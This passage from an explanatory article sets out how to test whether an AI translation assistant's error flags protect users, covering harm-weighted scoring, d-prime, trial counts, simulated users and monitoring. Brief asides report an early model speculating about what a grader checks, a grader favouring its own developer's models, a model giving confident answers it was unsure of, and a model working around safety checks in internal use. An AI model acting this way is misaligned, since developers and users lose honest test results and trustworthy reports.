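The test messages should look like real requests, including typing mistakes, because an assistant that recognises a test might flag more carefully in the test than it does for the tenant. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found an early version speculating about what a grader might check, although its task mentioned no grader, but saw no clear cases of this in the final model.

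### Do people decide better with the flags?

An assistant that passes may still write flags that people ignore or misunderstand, so the developer needs participants who depend on them:

1. **Screen the participants.** Ki and colleagues surveyed 165 people and invited the 98 who read English well and knew at most a few simple words and sentences of Spanish. Self-ratings are only a start. Han and colleagues also had participants rate some translations, and used the results to sort them by language skill. A developer could exclude anyone who spots errors in German without help.
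2. **Have bilingual experts grade the messages.** At least three should judge independently whether each message is safe to send and how much harm it could do, then discuss their disagreements. In the physician trial, Mehandru and colleagues used five levels of risk, from insignificant to life-threatening. For rent letters, translators can judge the meaning and a housing adviser the consequences. Some of the good messages should contain harmless flaws, so that rejecting everything odd is not a winning strategy.
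3. **Divide the participants at random.** One group sees the flags and the other sees the same messages without them.
4. **Record each decision to send, hold or change the message,** along with the time it took and the final text. Holding a message should cost something, as retranslation did in the experiment by Han and colleagues. Ki and colleagues paid a $2 bonus to anyone who got more than 70% of decisions right, which made a needless delay as costly as a dangerous message. Bonuses should reflect the real costs of the two mistakes.

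The developer can also ask users whether they like the flags, because people won't keep reading flags they hate. But users' liking, trust and confidence are weak evidence that the flags protect them. Someone who sends a bad letter and never learns that it was bad may be satisfied. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, people trusted the model's explanations slightly more than back-translation (4.11 out of 5 compared with 4.06), although back-translation raised accuracy by nearly twice as much. The physicians were also more confident in the quality labels than in back-translation, even though the labels exposed fewer of the dangerous errors.

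### Does the recipient understand?

The developer then shows the participants' final messages to people who read German but have not seen the originals. It asks these readers open questions such as "What will you do about the rent, and when?", because a question like "Will you expect the money by 15 October?" would give the answer away. The developer compares their answers with the meaning each sender stated before seeing any translation.

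The recipients should not know which messages came from users who saw flags. They should receive the final versions, because a flag can prompt a user to reword a sentence that was fine, as happened with the expired ID. If flags stop ten errors but lead users to introduce eight new ones, counting only the errors stopped would overstate the benefit.

A translation-quality score can't replace this step. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested whether readers could still tell how many people a short text was about after a model translated it into Arabic, Russian or Romanian. High translation quality was not associated with accurate counts. For the tenant's letter, the equivalent test is whether Mr Wagner knows when to expect the money.

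### Counting the harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 letters contain a harmful error. Without flags, users send all 1,000. With flags, they hold back 8 of the bad letters and 40 good ones. Each bad letter sent costs €300, and each good letter held back costs €2.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bad letters sent | 10 | 2 |
| Good letters held | 0 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 95.8% |
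| Total cost | €3,000 | €680 |

The flags prevent more than three quarters of the harm, but accuracy falls because every error has equal weight, so 40 small delays lower it five times as much as eight dangerous letters.

A *harm-weighted score* gives each mistake its own cost. If B is the number of bad messages in the test, the expected loss per message is

$$\pi \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{bad, sent}} L_i \; + \; (1-\pi) \times F \times K$$

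where π is the share of bad messages in ordinary use, L is the loss from each bad message that a participant sends, F is the share of good messages held, and K is the cost of holding one. A lower score is better. Using the ordinary share π matters because a test usually contains far more bad messages than real life does.

Suppose that out of ten bad messages, nine would cost the tenant €20 each and one would make her lose her home, a loss the experts value at €10,000. One set of flags stops the nine small errors, and another stops only the large one. If 5% of ordinary messages are bad, F is 10% and K is €2, the expected loss per message is €50.19 with the first set and €1.09 with the second. The first set would rank higher if we only counted the errors stopped.

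The weights are judgements, so the developer should publish them and check whether the result holds when they are halved or doubled. One enormous loss can also decide the score by chance, so the developer should count the most serious errors separately and have enough of them in the test to give a stable rate.

### Better judgement or more caution

Flags can lead people to stop more bad messages by helping them recognise those messages, or just by making them nervous about every message. To tell these two effects apart, a developer needs both the *hit rate* H, the share of bad messages that people stop, and the *false-alarm rate* F, the share of good messages that they stop.

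Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95% and −1.28 for 10%. Someone who stops good and bad messages equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they stop. A higher d′ means they are better at telling good messages from bad ones.

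Suppose a developer tests two designs:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages stopped (H) | 95% | 60% |
| Good messages stopped (F) | 60% | 10% |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.53 |

Design A's users stop far more bad messages than design B's, mainly because they are more cautious. They are slightly worse at telling bad messages from good ones. If the developer made B's warnings alarming enough that its users also held back 60% of the good messages, those users would stop about 96% of the bad ones, assuming their d′ stayed the same.

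That doesn't settle which design to release. In 2,000 messages of which 5% are bad, the results would be:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages sent | 5 | 40 |
| Good messages held | 1,140 | 190 |
| Cost if a bad message costs €20 and a hold €2 | €2,380 | €1,180 |
| Cost if a bad message costs €300 and a hold €2 | €3,780 | €12,380 |

Design A prevents 35 more bad messages than B but leads users to hold 950 more good ones, so it is better only if a bad message does more than 950/35, or about 27 times, as much harm as a needless hold. If only 1% of messages are bad, that ratio rises to about 141. A would be the better choice for allergy warnings and B for restaurant bookings. Even for allergies, developers should be wary of A, because people who hold more than half of their good messages may soon start ignoring the flags.

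The formula for d′ assumes that people's impressions of good and bad messages follow bell curves of equal width. Its result is infinite if someone stops all the bad messages or none of the good ones. Adding half a message to each count prevents this, but the result is still rough when there are few messages per person.

#### Applied to the published experiments

Ki and colleagues published counts of how decisions changed. These counts can be used to calculate d′ for each group before and after it saw its aid. The percentages below come from the same counts and differ slightly from those in the paper.

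| | Bad held, before → after | Good held, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 47% → 54% | 27% → 25% | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| Model explanations | 53% → 68% | 27% → 31% | 0.68 → 0.97 |
| Back-translation | 51% → 62% | 31% → 19% | 0.52 → 1.19 |
| Question tables | 54% → 69% | 22% → 15% | 0.86 → 1.53 |

Back-translation and question tables each raised d′, a measure of how well users tell good translations from bad ones, by 0.67. Explanations raised it by only 0.29, so much of their effect on bad translations came from making users more cautious about translations in general.

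The participants could also tell good translations from bad ones to some extent without any aid. They held back bad translations nearly twice as often as good ones, while someone with no clue would have held back both equally often. They had probably noticed Spanish words that look like English ones, or numbers that had changed. The tenant might find similar hints in a German letter, but would find hardly any in a Thai one.

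The physician trial's published averages don't give hit and false-alarm rates. The invented counts used earlier to explain the trial give a d′ of 0.75 for labels and 0.65 for back-translation. These values are close, so the two aids may have differed mainly in how cautious they made people. Mehandru and colleagues released their data, so someone could calculate the real values.

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, marking likely errors also encouraged caution, and the marks would have come out best in a test that ignored the downsides of caution.

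### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assistant flags every harmful error in 300 trials. If it really missed 1% of such errors, the chance of getting through all 300 without a miss would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

After n trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect result in 300 trials therefore rules out rates much above 1%, but not a rate of 1 in 200. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, as required for the consent form in the earlier example, would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

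Only messages with a harmful error count towards the 300. If 5% of ordinary messages have one, the developer would need about 6,000 to find 300, which is the main reason to plant errors. The messages must also be different, because thirty people judging the same ten errors would produce 300 decisions but very little evidence about how people would judge other errors.

Comparing two groups of people takes fewer decisions but more people than most experiments have used. Suppose flags raise the share of bad messages that people hold back from 50% to 65%. An experiment needs about 170 independent decisions on bad messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. But one person's decisions are correlated, because some people are cautious about everything. If each person judges ten bad messages and the correlation is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Each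 group then needs about 320 decisions, or 32 people. Ki and colleagues had 18 people per aid.

### What can distort the results

**Planted and natural errors.** Planted errors have known answers, and a developer can make as many as the test needs. They also tend to be easier to detect. GPT-4o detected planted errors almost perfectly but did poorly on a set of natural ones. The test should include both kinds and report their results separately. The best natural errors are the assistant's own, collected from drafts that bilingual people have checked.

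Another source is *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a growing collection of texts, images and recordings that strong models mistranslate, with rules for checking the answers. One item is a Latin prophecy that can mean either that a soldier will return safely or that he will die in war, depending on where the reader pauses. Most models gave only one meaning in German, but a good intermediary would have told the user about both. Since the collection contains only items that strong models mistranslated, a miss rate measured on it would be much higher than the rate for ordinary letters.

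In the experiment by Ki and colleagues and the physician trial, part of any improvement could come from a second look at the same message. Showing each participant a message only once avoids this. If the developer wants participants to decide twice, the no-flag group should do so too. If the flag group then improves from 50% to 70% and the no-flag group from 50% to 56%, the flags account for 14 of the 20 percentage points gained.

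Participants shouldn't learn after each decision whether they were right, because the tenant never does. Han and colleagues gave this feedback, and tracked learning by how far people's points on each question fell below the maximum. A developer can use the same measure to compare early and late decisions.

**Repeated warnings.** Half of the translations in the experiment by Ki and colleagues were bad, so the participants had good reason to stay alert. The tenant, however, may send 20 good letters before a bad one. A realistic test would last for weeks and contain few errors. With ten messages a day, 5% of them bad, each person would get seven bad messages in two weeks. If people stop most of the bad messages in the first week but not in the second, the flags are losing their effect.

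**Time pressure.** Ki and colleagues' participants took a median of 15 minutes to finish a task that included 40 decisions, which is less than 23 seconds per decision. A user may take longer when writing to a landlord, but perhaps not at a pharmacy counter. The developer should run part of the test with a realistic time limit, especially for live speech, where an untimed test measures very little.

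**Less-resourced languages.** A test built for German can't simply be translated into other languages, because the kinds of errors may differ. *Sunflower* (2025) describes models for Ugandan languages that volunteer speakers tried out. When volunteers wrote in Dopadhola, for which there was little training data, a model sometimes answered in Acholi, a related language. Nobody who tests only German would think to plant that error, and a user who reads neither Dopadhola nor Acholi wouldn't notice it. Speakers of each language need to suggest errors and grade the results. The average result over 40 languages could be excellent even if users of three of them get almost no protection.

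### Language models as users and graders

Testing with hundreds of participants is expensive, so a developer may want language models to play the tenant. But a model can still read German when instructed to pretend it can't, so it might hold back a letter because of the words "ab dem" rather than the flag. The developer can avoid this by withholding the German and showing the model only the tenant's request and the flag. If the model can't work out from these what is wrong or what to do next, the tenant probably can't either.

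Passing a test with simulated users is weaker evidence that real users are protected. A model reads the hundredth flag as carefully as the first, while a person may be in a hurry or stop paying attention. Models may also ask more questions than people do. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a building task. People almost never asked directly about an ambiguous reference, with only one possible instance, while the models sometimes asked straight away. An assistant that relies on the user to question an unclear flag would therefore look safer with simulated users than with real ones.

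Simulated users are more useful for generating variety. Harfi and colleagues used one to produce conversations in 24 communication styles, and gave the models in the simulation different information so that the scoring criteria didn't leak into the conversation. A developer could use the same method to check whether the assistant flags a wrong date both for people who write in fragments and for those who write long, polite requests.

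Models can also grade the assistant's responses. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 nano to sort answers into direct answers, questions and refusals, and Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, with people checking a random 10%. This kind of sorting is fairly easy, but judging whether a flag describes the German correctly is harder, and the grader may make the same mistakes as the assistant. If both take "eventuell" ("possibly") to mean "eventually", the grader will not find the error in the letter.

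A grader may also favour its own developer's models. Anthropic had Claude models score the safety of another AI's work from 0 to 10, and sometimes told them that Claude had done it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave up to 0.4 points more when told this, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. Because the work came from a different model, the test did not check whether a grader favours writing it recognises as its own. A developer should hide the assistant's name, use a grader from another company and compare its verdicts with those of bilingual people.

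For harmful errors, people should read every response. If the grader wrongly passes one miss in 20, a result of "no misses in 300" is no longer safe to publish. A bilingual person could probably read 300 short flags in a day or two, which is worth the time because the number of misses is the most important number in the test.

### After release

New versions of a model can behave differently, so the developer should repeat the assistant test with every update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released two months after Opus 4.8, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, although it was more accurate overall. The card's contents no longer list the test of code summaries, so readers can't see whether the 3.7% has gone up or down.

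Developers also have to monitor real use, where they can't plant errors in people's letters. If users agree to share the data, developers can track how often people act on each kind of flag, how quickly they dismiss it, and whether the recipient's reply suggests a misunderstanding. If Mr Wagner writes "Which fee do you mean?", the assistant can translate the question and also record a possible failure. Developers can also leave out a few low-stakes flags at random, such as those about tone, to see whether they make any difference, but they shouldn't leave out flags about promises or doses.

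Silence from users proves little, so bilingual reviewers also need to check a sample of messages, but a purely random sample finds rare errors slowly. If one message in 1,000 contains a harmful error without a flag, the chance that 300 random messages include none is

$$0.999^{300} \approx 74\%$$

Reviewers will find more problems by concentrating on messages with amounts, dates, medicines or legal terms, and on languages with few users. They should also read some messages at random, to catch problems nobody thought to look for.

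Automatic monitoring can check every response, but it catches only the problems it recognises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That rate could still mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million responses. For translations, the number of errors reported would also depend on whether the monitor can spot a wrong preposition, so the developer should test the monitor on planted errors too.

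If a harmful error reaches users, the developer should tell them what the letter actually said and offer a correction. It should then add the error to the test set and search earlier messages for the same mistake.

### A pass mark

A developer could publish the following standard for everyday letters from English into German:

> The assistant was tested on 300 different messages with a harmful error, at least 100 of them natural, and exposed every error without being asked. It gave false warnings on at most 15 of 300 matched clean messages. Among people who read no German, those who saw flags had at most half the harm-weighted loss per message of a group without flags, and the share of good messages they held back was at most 5 percentage points higher. In 300 ordinary messages that users chose to send, no recipient misunderstood anything in a way that experts rated as harmful.

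The developer would publish the harm weights, confidence intervals and test date with the result, and would run the test separately for each language. The numbers are a proposal for letters where a mistake costs hundreds of euros. With no misses in 300 cases, both the assistant's miss rate and the rate of harmful misunderstandings are probably below 1%. That standard would be far too lenient for a consent form, which needs a qualified person anyway.

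The standard for users is hard to meet. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, the four aids reduced the number of bad translations people sent by 14% to 33%, so if all of those translations were equally harmful, none of the aids would have halved the loss. An assistant that corrects its own errors or asks for the rent in euros might do better than one that leaves the user to decide. If an assistant passes the first part but fails the second, its developer can truthfully say that it flags errors, but not that it protects people who can't read the letter.
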